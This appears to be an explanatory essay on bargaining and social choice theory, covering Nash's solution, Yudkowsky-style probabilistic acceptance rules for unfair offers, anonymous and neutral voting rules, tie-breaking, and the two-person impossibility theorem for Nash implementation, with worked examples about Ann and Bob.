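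The theorem also doesn't show that bargaining theory needs to measure how intensely people want things. In de Clippel's model, people rank lotteries over bundles of goods, and the rule is allowed to use those rankings. He restates efficiency, anonymity and independence in terms of goods, and adds the requirement that preferences about unavailable options make no difference. These requirements and two technical conditions yield Nash's solution. Ann and Bob's rankings of lotteries are therefore enough to determine Nash's solution, although their rankings of sure outcomes alone are not.

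### Without a disagreement point

Nash's solution also requires us to know what happens if talks fail. Suppose Ann and Bob must choose one of five options, or a lottery over them, and have no fallback whose utility could serve as the zero point. We can then rescale either person's utilities or add any constant to them without changing the problem.

| Option | Ann | Bob |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 15 |
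| 2 | 8 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 |

The table is symmetric, so a symmetric and efficient solution that picks a single pair of utilities must pick option 3. If options 4 and 5 turn out to be impossible, independence requires the solution to stay at option 3.

But we can also divide Ann's utilities by 12, then subtract 12 from Bob's and divide the result by 3. The three remaining options become (0, 1), (⅔, ⅔) and (1, 0). This problem is symmetric too, and its only efficient point with equal utilities is option 2. A solution cannot pick both, so symmetry, efficiency and independence are incompatible when neither scale has a fixed zero or unit.

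A disagreement point at (0, 0) removes the contradiction, because the second change of scale would move that point to (0, −4) and the smaller problem would no longer be symmetric. Nash's solution stays at option 3, where the product is 144, compared with 112 at option 2.

Independence is the natural condition to give up if there is no disagreement point, because the options on the table are then the only evidence of how much each person has at stake, and removing any of them can change that evidence. Options 4 and 5 were Ann's two favorites. Without them, option 3 is her best available result and Bob's worst, so it's reasonable to expect her to give some ground.

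## Two bargainers with different standards of fairness

Of the three ways to divide the $100, Ann prefers Nash's, which gives her $66.67, and Bob prefers an equal split. If neither will settle for less, both get nothing, even though each can truthfully say that their standard is anonymous and efficient. Nalebuff expects each side to pick whichever standard favours it. People also sincerely disagree about what is fair. *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, by CORE Econ, reports that responders in Papua New Guinea commonly turned down ultimatum offers of more than half, either because they disliked unequal results or because they didn't want to owe a favour.

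An arbitrator could impose one standard. Without an arbitrator, Ann and Bob each need a policy for offers that they consider unfair.

### Refusing some of the time

Suppose Ann makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and can predict how Bob will respond. If he accepted everything, she would offer him next to nothing, but if he refused everything below $50, he would lose the deal with someone who sincerely thought $49.99 was Bob's fair share. The wiki page *Ultimatum Game* describes a compromise that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested informally. Bob always accepts any offer of at least what he thinks is his fair share. If Ann asks for more than he thinks fair, he accepts with a probability just low enough that she gains nothing by asking.

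Ann cares only about her average winnings. If she asks for *a* dollars and Bob accepts with probability *p*, she expects *pa*, so Bob needs to keep *p* slightly below 50/*a*. When she asks for $66.67, he accepts with probability just under 0.75. She then expects just under $50, he expects about $25, and about a quarter of the $100 is lost on average. Because Bob is cautious, with square-root utility, he values a 75% chance of $33.33 only as much as $18.75 for certain.

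The waste is deliberate. If Bob always accepted, Ann would earn an extra $16.67 by believing in Nash's solution, or pretending to, and even more by holding a standard that gave her $80. Under the rule, neither standard earns her anything extra, so Bob doesn't need to work out whether she is sincere. *Probabilistic Negotiation* quotes a later story by Yudkowsky in which a teacher tells children that the aim is to leave neither side with a reason to distort its view of what is fair, not to retaliate.

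Other rules also deter Ann from making unfair offers, but lose more money to rejections. If Bob accepted with a probability equal to the share he is offered, Ann would still do best by proposing an equal split. But Samin (2024) points out in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* that Bob would then accept 40% of the money only 40% of the time, compared with 83% under Yudkowsky's rule. Real responders also reject low offers more often than they need to in order to deter them. In the results that *Ultimatum Game* cites, they accepted $4 out of $10 in 79% of cases, $3 in 45% and $1 in 20%, so proposers who tried to keep $6 earned $4.74 on average and those who tried to keep $9 earned $1.80.

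If Bob makes the offer, Ann can use the same rule, but she has to calculate with his utilities. He asks for $50, which is worth 7.07 to him, and she thinks he deserves $33.33, which is worth 5.77. She should accept with probability just under 5.77/7.07, or about 82%. If she calculated in dollars, she would accept only two thirds of the time, which would punish him more than necessary because he is risk-averse.

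### Two fair points and the space below them

Yudkowsky's original proposal used no probabilities. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), two agents get 8 each if they fail to cooperate. The first thinks (12, 12) is fair and the second thinks (11, 13) is. If the first accepted (11, 13), it would reward the second for holding a self-serving standard. But it can safely accept (10, 11), which gives both agents more than 8, because the second gets less than the 12 that the first considers fair. The second can also accept (10, 11), because the first gets less than the 11 that the second considers fair.

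A reader of the post suggested accepting (11, 13) with probability 80%, which gives the second agent 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12 on average. That leaves the second agent indifferent between the two standards, so the later rule uses a slightly lower probability.

On a graph with Ann's money on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis, every full division of the $100 lies on the line from (100, 0) to (0, 100). Ann's fair point is (66.67, 33.33) and Bob's is (50, 50). A vertical line down from Bob's point meets a horizontal line left from Ann's point at (50, 33.33), where each person gets what the other thinks they deserve. Stuart Armstrong proposed this outcome in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. Ann gets the same $50 as under the acceptance rule, but Bob gets $33.33 instead of an average of $25. Refusing an offer destroys the whole $100, while Armstrong's outcome destroys only the disputed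 $16.67.

However, Ann's share no longer depends on her claim. She gets $50 whether she thinks Bob deserves $33.33 or $1, so she can hurt him, or threaten to, without losing anything herself. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by making the two lines lean inwards, so a person who insists on a lopsided standard also loses a little.

Garrabrant, Eisenstat and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, give an example in which the penalty is one tenth. If Bob falls $10 short of what he considers fair, he insists that Ann fall at least $1 short of what he considers fair for her, and Ann does the same to him. With Ann claiming $66.67 and Bob claiming $50, their shares *A* and *B* then satisfy

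*A* = 50 − (50 − *B*)/10 and *B* = 33.33 − (66.67 − *A*)/10,

which gives Ann $48.15 and Bob $31.48. The table shows how Ann's claim affects both of them when Bob always considers an equal split fair. Each cell gives Ann's money and then Bob's.

| Ann's claim for herself | Bob sometimes refuses (averages) | Each gets what the other thinks fair | The same, with a penalty of one tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
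| $50 | $50, $50 | $50, $50 | $50, $50 |
| $66.67 | Just under $50, $25 | $50, $33.33 | $48.15, $31.48 |
| $80 | Just under $50, $12.50 | $50, $20 | $46.67, $16.67 |

In the last column, Ann does best to adopt Bob's standard. But if Ann kept her claim at $66.67, Bob would do best to adopt her standard. The penalty gives both a reason to agree but doesn't determine who should give way.

Garrabrant and colleagues generalise the idea to any number of players. Their programs can consult an oracle, a device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult it. Each player has a set of outcomes that it does not count as exploitation. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto efficient among those in every player's set. Such an outcome exists if every player, whatever the others do, has a response that leads to an outcome in its set, and if these responses don't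 change too abruptly as the others' choices change. A player that counts anything less than the whole $100 as exploitation may have no such response.

In their example, two players face a prisoner's dilemma in which full cooperation gives each of them 1, and each thinks it deserves 1.1 while the other deserves 0.8. With the penalty of one tenth, the mutually acceptable outcomes form a kite whose tip gives each player 23/30, or about 0.77. Garrabrant and colleagues note that every outcome becomes Pareto efficient if there is also a third party who has no moves but wants the total of the other two payoffs to be as low as possible. The procedure could then select mutual defection, so they developed a more complex version for such cases.

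### When two such bargainers do badly

The waste grows with the gap between the standards. If Ann and Bob each thought they deserved $90, Armstrong's outcome would give them $10 each and destroy $80. Under the acceptance rule, Bob would agree to Ann's demand about one time in nine, so he would get about $1.11 on average.

Even rare refusals are serious when failing to agree is disastrous. Samin applies the rule to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Winning is worth 5, a fair result is worth 2, and a crash is worth -100 to each driver. The rule is to swerve about 97% of the time against a driver who has committed to going straight, which is much better than never swerving but leaves about a 3% chance of a crash.

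Bob must also make his refusals final. Otherwise Ann can ask for $66.67 and offer an equal split if he refuses, which gives her an expected 0.75 × 66.67 + 0.25 × 50 = $62.50. No money is wasted, but nothing deters her from asking for more than half. Samin proposes that Bob turn down every early offer and randomise only over the last one. This requires him to know which offer is the last. Ann might also have an honest reason to make a better offer, such as finding that her alternative was worse than she had thought. Bob loses a worthwhile deal if he ignores that offer, but he invites bluffing if he considers it.

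Outcomes below the Pareto frontier have the same problem. Once Ann and Bob have settled on $50 and $33.33, both would gain by sharing the remaining $16.67, but Armstrong acknowledged that negotiating over it could bring the threats back.

Ann could also announce that she fixed her demand before hearing Bob's policy. Samin replies that Bob should use the same probabilities whenever and however she committed, because an exception for early commitments would encourage people to make them. But Ann could apply the same reasoning to Bob's policy and refuse to reward him for having one. *Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that nobody has derived a solution to this standoff from first principles.

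### Who fixes the reference point

Bob can use the acceptance rule to defend a standard of fairness, but the rule doesn't determine which standard he should hold. In 2013 Yudkowsky assumed a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asked how to implement it.

*Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, a 2026 post, shows how much depends on this assumption. Yudkowsky's readers generally hold that people should not give in to threats. If Ann plans to keep $9 of $10 and Bob says he will reject any offer below $5, leaving them both with nothing, he seems to be threatening her. One reply is that insisting on a fair share is not a threat, while insisting on more is. But then we need a standard of fairness to recognise a threat, so we can't derive that standard from the ban on threats. Another reply is that payoff numbers alone can't supply the standard either, because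 their scale is arbitrary.

Yudkowsky's acceptance rule deals with lies about what is fair, but it does not deter lies about utilities. Suppose Bob convinces Ann that he values money exactly as she does. Nash's solution then gives them $50 each, so by her own standard she should accept an equal split every time, and Bob gains $16.67 by lying. According to *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky was responding to Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution on the Pareto frontier removes every incentive to lie about one's utilities.

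Some theorists have tried to show that bargainers would converge on one standard. Nalebuff points to a result by Eric van Damme (1986), who devised a procedure for resolving disagreements over solutions and found that it leads to Nash's. If two people's solutions conflict, neither may get more than their own solution gave them, and both then apply their solutions again to the outcomes that remain. Suppose Ann backs Nash's solution and Bob backs the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Bob's demand starts at $38.20, falls to about $35.60 in the second round and keeps falling towards $33.33. Ann's demand stays at $66.67, because the outcomes removed in each round don't affect Nash's solution. But if Bob backed an equal split of the money instead, that division would survive every round, and he would never have to concede anything. The procedure favours Nash's solution only among people who already agree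 to judge a division by its utilities.

*Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous Diffractor, approaches this case differently. The series it belongs to argues that Nash's solution, the Shapley value (which pays people according to what they add to each possible group) and the "CoCo" value are special cases of one another. The CoCo value, short for cooperation and competition, applies when people can pay each other and care only about average winnings.

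Suppose Ann and Bob sell hot dogs. Ann would earn $200 alone at the beach, and Bob would earn $50 alone at the airport. If both went to the beach, Ann would earn $100 and Bob $50. The CoCo value first splits the highest joint total of $250 equally, giving each of them $125. It then moves $25 from Bob to Ann, which is half the gap between their earnings when both are at the beach. Ann ends up with $150 and Bob with $100, so she pays him $50 to stay at the airport.

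This convergence doesn't settle the dispute over the $100, because for a simple bargaining problem the general solution is Nash's, which is Ann's standard, and Bob has no new reason to accept it. The hot-dog payments also depend on how much damage each seller could do to the other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions*, a later post in the series, looks for a replacement that rewards threats less. The replacement that Diffractor eventually proposed, the ROSE value, can select several outcomes for the same bargaining problem, so Ann and Bob could still favour different ones.

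### Drift in standards

Suppose that one in ten people in Bob's position accepts $33.33 without complaint, and Ann can't tell who they are. If the others still accept three quarters of the time, demanding $66.67 earns her about $51.67 on average, so it pays. To deter her, the others must accept no more than about 72% of the time. The more people give in, the more often the others must refuse, which wastes more money. If three quarters of people gave in, even certain refusal by the rest would not deter her. Yudkowsky made a similar point in the discussion of his 2013 post, arguing that the penalty has to be steep enough to maintain a standard even when a few people accept less.

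Changing one's standard of fairness after refusals reduces the waste but lets a stubborn opponent shift that standard. A commenter on Samin's post worried that in complicated real-life disputes, people who never update their standard might waste nearly as much as people who never give in. Samin replied that adults dealing with strangers should probably not update theirs, and certainly not towards anything asymmetric.

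The same choice arises for learning algorithms. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) found that algorithms designed to learn cooperation often fail to cooperate when the agents prefer different cooperative outcomes. It proposed "norm-adaptive" agents that can switch between standards. These cooperated more, but an agent that adapts more readily is easier to exploit.

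In experiments reported in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models accepted most offers, while people made concessions out of a sense of fairness. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), language models bargained over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. Instructions to be fair helped them agree, but they interpreted fairness differently depending on which vehicles they represented, and some negotiations still ended in deadlock.

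### A fallback that needs no shared standard

Two parties can also limit the damage without agreeing on what is fair. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, study players who bargain through programs that can read each other's code. In one example, with Ann and Bob as the players, the two must choose the same time for a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to Ann and 1 to Bob, the second is worth 1 to Ann and 3 to Bob, and the third is worth 1 to each. If both insist on their favourite, they don't meet and both get 0.

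The programs can keep their original demands but fall back on the third slot if those demands clash. This fallback gives Bob no more than he would get by conceding completely, so Ann can offer it without losing more by resisting. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is willing to fall back at least to the point where both get their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. The assumptions include that the players commit independently and expect nobody to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

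For the $100, this guarantee is worthless, because the worst efficient division gives a person nothing, just as failed talks do. It matters when failed talks would leave someone worse off than conceding everything. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé et al., 2024) gives the example of two countries disputing a territory worth 100, where a war would cost each of them 50. The fallback spares them the war but doesn't guarantee either of them any territory. The paper notes that Yudkowsky's 2013 procedure provides the same guarantee when both sides follow it, although he did not prove that each side would choose to.

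Ann also has to make the fallback conditional. If she offered it to everyone, Bob could hold out for his favourite slot and lose nothing when she refused. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, acknowledges that one of the 2024 algorithms has this flaw and suggests that a program should withhold the fallback from anyone who bargains harder because of it.

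## Choosing a single outcome without a lottery, and with one

Ann and Bob could avoid arguing about standards of fairness by agreeing in advance on a rule that uses only their rankings of the options. Suppose there are three options, *a*, *b* and *c*. Ann and Bob want the rule to be anonymous, neutral (renaming the options renames the choice in the same way) and resolute (it always picks exactly one option, with no ties or lotteries).

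Suppose Ann ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*, and Bob ranks them *b*, *a*, *c*. If they swap rankings, anonymity requires the rule to make the same choice as before. But we get the same new pair of rankings if Ann and Bob keep their places and *a* and *b* trade names. Neutrality therefore requires a rule that chose *a* to switch to *b*, and a rule that chose *b* to switch to *a*. The rule can meet both requirements only by choosing *c*, which both of them rank last.

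If *c* means leaving the plot empty, Ann and Bob get nothing, although each would rather have the other's favourite. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) shows by the same argument that no such rule exists when *a* and *b* are the only options.

The conflict arises for only some pairs of rankings. The table lists the best that a rule meeting all three conditions can do with Ann's ranking fixed at *a*, *b*, *c*.

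| Bob's ranking | Choice | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* | Both like it best |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | *a* | Swapping *b* and *c* has the same effect as swapping people, so only *a* is possible |
| *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* | Swapping *a* and *c* has the same effect, so only *b* is possible |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | *b* | No symmetry restricts the choice, and *b* is efficient |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | *a* | No symmetry restricts the choice, and *a* is efficient |
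| *b*, *a*, *c* | *c* | Swapping *a* and *b* has the same effect, so only *c* is possible |

Neutrality then settles the cases in which Ann has a different ranking. If all rankings are equally likely, an efficient choice is impossible one time in six. The proportion is the same with four options and falls to one in fifteen with five. Real disputes are not random, however, and it is common for two people to each prefer their own plan and rank the other's second.

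### Moulin's conditions

Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, set out two theorems by Hervé Moulin that cover any number of people *n* and options *m*:

- An anonymous, neutral and resolute rule exists exactly when *m* is not a sum of divisors of *n* that exceed 1. The same divisor may appear more than once in the sum.
- A rule that is also efficient exists exactly when no prime number that divides *n* is as small as *m* or smaller.

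With two people, the only divisor greater than 1 is 2, and sums of twos are the even numbers. Rules of the first kind therefore exist only when the number of options is odd. With four options, for example, they fail when Ann ranks the options *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* and Bob ranks them *b*, *a*, *d*, *c*. Swapping *a* with *b* and *c* with *d* has the same effect as swapping the two people, and it moves every option, so the rule cannot choose any of them.

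Efficiency always fails with two people, because the prime 2 divides *n* and there are always at least two options. The table lists, for some other group sizes, the numbers of options (two or more) that allow such rules.

| People | Anonymous, neutral, resolute | Also efficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Odd numbers | None |
| 3 | Numbers not divisible by 3 | 2 |
| 6 | None | None |
| 7 | Numbers not divisible by 7 | 2 to 6 |
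| 15 | 2, 4 and 7 | 2 |

The proof of the second theorem extends the example of Ann and Bob. If a prime *p* divides *n* and is no larger than *m*, we can split the people into *p* equal groups and pick *p* options that everyone puts at the top. Each group ranks these options in the same circular order, starting one place later than the group before. If each group takes the next group's ranking, and the last takes the first's, the effect is the same as renaming the options, so the rule cannot choose one of the *p* over the others. With three people and three options, this is the Condorcet cycle, with rankings *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*.

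Giving up efficiency can lead to outcomes that are bad for everyone. Campbell and Kelly (2015), in *The finer structure of resolute, neutral, and anonymous social choice correspondences*, found that when the number of options *m* exceeds the smallest prime dividing the number of people *n*, every anonymous and neutral rule that picks a single outcome sometimes picks one that everyone ranks near the bottom. With two people, it can be the option both rank last. For any odd number of options, suppose Bob's ranking is Ann's with her first and second options swapped, her third and fourth swapped, and so on. Only the last option keeps its place, so the rule must choose it.

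An efficient rule that treats all people alike and all options alike cannot avoid ties, but the ties need not be large. Ozkes and Sanver prove that with two people such a rule sometimes has to leave two options tied and never has to leave more. Their method of narrowing down larger ties keeps the options with the most first places and repeats this step until nothing changes. If Ann ranks *x*, *y*, *z* and Bob ranks *z*, *y*, *x*, scoring options by their average rank gives a three-way tie, which the method reduces to *x* and *z*. It drops *y*, the option both rank second, although choosing *y* alone would have met all four conditions. People looking for a compromise may therefore prefer the larger tie.

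### Who or what breaks the tie

Bubboloni and Gori (2016), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, describe two standard ways to break ties. A committee can rank the options in advance, in what is called an agenda, and choose the highest-ranked of the tied options, which gives up neutrality. It can instead appoint one member to break ties according to their own preferences, which gives up anonymity. Both methods keep the rule efficient.

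An appointed tie-breaker may matter little in a large group, but when two people disagree over two options, the tie-breaker is a dictator. *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) proves that no milder form of equality avoids this. Suppose *a* wins when Ann votes for it and Bob votes for *b*. Neutrality means that *b* wins when they swap votes. If Bob votes with Ann instead, the extra support can't make her option lose, so Ann's choice always wins.

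Dhar and colleagues then ask only that everyone have equal influence. They measure influence as the chance that a person's vote decides the result, using two standard indices. The vote is counted as voters join one side in a random order (the Shapley–Shubik index) or after a random set of the other voters has joined it (the Banzhaf index). Under the Shapley–Shubik index, a fair rule exists for every group of two or more people unless its size is a power of 2. Under the Banzhaf index, only groups of 2, 4 and 8 lack one. Six people can use the rule based on the icosahedron, but two people cannot get equal influence under either index.

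With three or more options, a tie-breaker's privilege can be smaller. Ann and Bob could follow the table and let Ann decide only in the last row, where the symmetry leaves no efficient choice. They would then build *b* whenever Bob's ranking was *c*, *b*, *a*, even though Ann prefers *a*. Xia calls rules of this type "most equitable" refinements and proves that they exist for a wide range of voting problems. They satisfy anonymity and neutrality wherever some way of breaking the original rule's ties could.

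An agenda that puts the workshop above the orchard has the same effect as appointing Ann if she is the one who wants workshops, though it looks more impartial because it names nobody. Real agendas can also change what people propose. According to *Introduction to the Theory of Voting*, French electoral law breaks ties in favour of the older candidate, so parties favour older candidates in some elections.

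Bias towards an option is sometimes justified. Many legislatures favour the status quo on purpose, and two bargainers may have good reasons to treat "no deal" differently from every deal. Bubboloni and Gori therefore study a weaker neutrality that divides the options into classes and requires equal treatment only within each class. Ann and Bob still face the conflict if the rule must treat even one pair of options alike, because the proof with *a*, *b* and *c* never swaps *c* with anything.

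Ozkes and Sanver suggest another weakening, consequential neutrality, which requires only that the rule choose each option for the same number of combinations of rankings. Ann and Bob can meet it with a version of rock-paper-scissors. If they have the same favourite, they choose it. Otherwise the workshop beats the orchard, the orchard beats the garage and the garage beats the workshop. The rule is anonymous, efficient and resolute, and each option wins in 12 of the 36 combinations. It works for any odd number of options if each beats equally many others. But consequential neutrality counts every combination equally, however often it arises, so if Ann and Bob only ever disagree about the workshop and the orchard, the workshop can win every time.

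With just two options, an efficient rule cannot satisfy even this. Ann and Bob can rank the options in four combinations. They agree in two of these, so efficiency gives each option one win. Anonymity requires the same choice in the other two, so one option wins in three of the four combinations.

Feys (2026) argues in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* that an anonymous rule can't rank one contestant above another if a symmetry of the available information exchanges them. Breaking the tie then requires something outside that information, such as a random draw or the alphabetical order of names. Feys gives the example of Wimbledon, which introduced a short playoff at 12–12 in the final set after John Isner beat Nicolas Mahut 70–68 in 2010. In Feys's view, this only moves the arbitrariness elsewhere, but a playoff seems less arbitrary than alphabetical order because it produces new evidence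 about who plays better.

Ann and Bob could also look for information beyond their rankings, since their utilities may not mirror each other even when their rankings do. Suppose that Ann gives *a* utility 1 and *b* utility 0.9, Bob gives *b* utility 1 and *a* utility 0.2, and both give *c* utility 0. A rule that uses utilities can pick *b* without favouring a name or a label. But it requires a way to compare the two scales, and it gives both of them a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

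### Handing out objects

When two people want the same indivisible object, giving it to neither satisfies anonymity, just as choosing *c* did. Kondo and Serizawa note that anonymous rules exist if people can go without an object, the simplest being to give nobody anything.

Their own rule for two people and two objects, described earlier, gives the same results as letting person 1 own *a* and person 2 own *b* and having them trade whenever both gain. Whether the rule looks impartial therefore depends on whether the initial ownership was impartial. If ownership counts as an input, so that people who swap tastes also swap property, the rule is fully anonymous.

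This escape is closed to three people. Suppose a rule must satisfy only a weak condition, that when two people with *different* preferences swap them, they also swap objects. Let Ann and Bob have the same preferences and Carol have others, and suppose that the rule gives *a* to Ann, *b* to Bob and *c* to Carol. Three swaps lead to a contradiction:

| | Ann gets | Bob gets | Carol gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
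| Start | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Bob and Carol swap preferences | *a* | *c* | *b* |
| Ann and Bob swap preferences | *c* | *a* | *b* |
| Ann and Carol swap preferences | *b* | *a* | *c* |

At the end, everyone has the preferences they started with, but Ann and Bob have exchanged objects. The condition does not cover a direct swap between them because their preferences are the same. Carol lets them trade places indirectly, which is impossible with only two people.

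The argument doesn't rely on efficiency, so with three people and three objects, even a wasteful rule can't satisfy the weak condition. With more people, Kondo and Serizawa need a further requirement, such as efficiency, to determine what the bystanders get. They also prove that, for three or more people, no strategy-proof rule satisfies a still weaker condition that applies only when everyone's preferences differ. They conclude that impartial assignment almost inevitably requires chance. The usual method is to draw an order at random and let people choose in turn, which for two people is a coin toss.

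### What a coin toss costs

A coin toss solves the problem with *a*, *b* and *c*. Ann and Bob choose *a* if it lands heads and *b* if it lands tails, and swapping the people or the options doesn't change the lottery. Both results are efficient, and no other lottery would make one of them better off without hurting the other. Armbruster and Boge's *Efficient, Anonymous, and Neutral Group Decision Procedures* (1983) shows that groups of any size can meet all three conditions if their procedure can include chance moves.

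A coin toss can be inefficient when a compromise is available. Suppose *a* gives Ann and Bob utilities of (1, 0), *b* gives them (0, 1), and a third option *d* gives them both the same utility. A coin toss between *a* and *b* gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both would be better off with *d* if it gives them more than 0.5.

| Value of *d* to each | Always choose *d* | Toss a coin for *a* or *b* |
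| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | Efficient ex ante and ex post | Efficient ex post, wasteful ex ante |
| 0.4 | Efficient ex post, wasteful ex ante | Efficient ex ante and ex post |

Ann ranks the outcomes *a*, *d*, *b* in both rows, and Bob ranks them *b*, *d*, *a*. An anonymous and neutral rule that uses only rankings must therefore assign the same probabilities in both rows, with *a* and *b* equally likely. Given that equality, ex ante efficiency requires the probabilities of *a* and *b* to be zero in the first row and one half in the second, so no such rule can always be efficient ex ante, with or without lotteries.

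In this situation, the resolute rule in the earlier table always picks the compromise, even if it is worth only 0.01 to each party. A coin toss over favourites, which economists call random dictatorship, never picks it, even if it is worth 0.99. Nash's solution gets both cases right because it uses utilities, but the parties may lie when a rule asks for their utilities. If telling the truth must always be in each party's interest, random dictatorship is almost the only anonymous option left.

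### Is a fair chance fair?

Economists have argued about whether an equal chance makes up for an unequal result ever since Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, criticised a theorem by John Harsanyi.

Harsanyi assumed that society, like a rational individual, should rank lotteries by expected utility, and that it should be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. He concluded that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, set out Diamond's counterexample. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens. It can give the good to the first or toss a coin for it. If the citizens' interests count equally, the government is indifferent about which one gets the good. Expected utility theory then requires it to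 be indifferent between either gift and the coin toss, since the toss only mixes two equally good results. If the good is worth 1 to whoever receives it, total expected utility is 1 in every case. Yet many people think the toss is better, because it gives both citizens a chance.

Epstein and Segal build this intuition into an axiom. If society is indifferent between two lotteries, and one person prefers the first while another prefers the second, then society must strictly prefer tossing a coin between them. Together with their other axioms, this requires a welfare function that is quadratic in people's expected utilities and favours balance. One example is

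*W* = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + *u*₁*u*₂,

which gives 1 for handing the good to either person and 1.25 for the coin toss.

Suppose Bob wins the toss. If we apply the same function again, giving him the good is worth 1 and a second toss is worth 1.25, so tossing again ranks higher, as it will after every toss. To justify stopping, anyone who values the coin toss has to say that Ann's lost chance still counts, even though it can no longer affect what she gets. That seems reasonable, and people say it whenever they tell a loser that the draw was fair, but it means that the fairness of a result depends on its history.

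Peitler's *Rational Bargaining* sides with Harsanyi and applies his view to arbitration. An arbitrator who has a single item to award and follows expected utility theory values a coin toss halfway between the two awards, so the toss can't be better than both. Nash's solution recommends only the toss, so it is not rational in this sense. Peitler turns this point into an axiom called *no benefit of randomization*, which requires any option that is among the best without lotteries to remain among the best when lotteries become available.

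The example with *d* shows how Nash's solution breaks this axiom. If *d* is worth 0.4 to each person and there is no coin, the solution picks *d*, because the product of utilities is 0.16 for *d* and zero for *a* and *b*. If Ann and Bob find a coin, the solution switches to the toss, which has a product of 0.25. Peitler's alternative, the relative utilitarian solution, sets each person's utility to 0 for disagreement and 1 for their best option, then picks whatever gives the highest total. If *d* is worth 0.7 to each, its total is 1.4, so the solution picks *d*. If *d* is worth 0.4, its total is only 0.8, so the solution picks *a*, *b* or any lottery between them, which all tie with a total of 1.

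Peitler offers three explanations for why tossing a coin seems better than simply giving the item to Ann. People may care about how others treat them, in which case a public toss gives the loser something that a secret toss would not, and an arbitrator can rationally prefer it. The toss is also an obvious way to break a tie between equally good awards, and it stops a biased arbitrator from choosing a friend. Without these advantages, Peitler thinks, a secret coin toss is no fairer than a direct award. On this account, fairness means giving both parties equal consideration, which an arbitrator can do while deciding for one of them. Peitler points out that the American Arbitration Association reports clear decisions for one side in over 94.5% of cases. That figure is weak evidence about ties, however, since one side presumably has the better case in most disputes.

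The secret coin is a good test, and it weakens the idea that chance is valuable in itself. It is consistent with the experiments by Bolton and colleagues, whose participants knew whether the draw was biased. But the third explanation gives up more than Peitler suggests, because Peitler assumes an unbiased arbitrator. People ask for anonymous procedures largely because they can't assume that, and a coin is one of the few devices that an arbitrator cannot bias towards a friend.

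Peitler's solution also doesn't settle the hardest part of the decision, which is choosing between *a* and *b* when they tie. Without a coin, Ann and Bob still need an agenda or an appointed tie-breaker. They also lose the compromise, because the solution selects an outcome that gives one person everything over one that gives each of them 0.4.

The coin toss is also awkward to defend when the compromise is worth 0.49 to each person. Ann and Bob both slightly prefer the toss, although it will leave one of them with nothing. An arbitrator who cares how equal they end up would impose the compromise against both their wishes. An arbitrator who respects their wishes has to accept a very unequal result for an expected gain of 0.01 each.

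## The two-person impossibility theorem for Nash equilibrium

To apply any of these rules, an arbitrator has to find out what Ann and Bob want. Suppose the arbitrator asks each of them to write down a use for the plot, builds it if they name the same one, and otherwise leaves the plot empty. This mechanism is symmetric, but it has an inefficient Nash equilibrium. If both write "shed", neither gains by writing something else, because a mismatch would leave the plot empty, yet both would rather have the workshop.

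A theorem from the 1970s proves that no mechanism for two people can always avoid such problems without putting one of them in charge. Leonid Hurwicz and David Schmeidler published it in 1978. It also follows from work by Maskin that circulated from 1977 and appeared in print in 1999. In the version that Maskin and Sjöström give, it has three premises:

- There are two people, and each of them might have any strict ranking of the outcomes.
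- The social choice rule selects only weakly efficient outcomes, meaning that no alternative would be better for both people.
- Some mechanism implements the rule in Nash equilibrium, so that for every combination of rankings the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those the rule selects.

The conclusion is that the rule is dictatorial. The rule may select several outcomes at once, so allowing ties does not help.

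### The proof

Say that Ann can always reach an outcome if, whatever message Bob sends, she has a message that produces it.

For every outcome, one of the two must be able to reach it whatever message the other sends. Suppose this were false for the workshop. Then Bob would have a message that put the workshop out of Ann's reach, and Ann would have one that put it out of Bob's. If they sent these messages, the outcome would be something else, say the shed. Now suppose that both rank the workshop first and the shed second. Neither can get the workshop by changing only their own message, and neither prefers anything else to the shed, so the two messages are an equilibrium. But both would prefer the workshop, so the outcome is not Pareto efficient.

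The same person must also have this power over every outcome. Suppose Ann could always reach the workshop and Bob could always reach the orchard. If these were their respective favourites, Ann would change her message whenever the outcome wasn't the workshop, and Bob would change his whenever it wasn't the orchard. There would then be no equilibrium, even though the rule must select an outcome.

One person can therefore always reach everything, and gets their favourite in every equilibrium.

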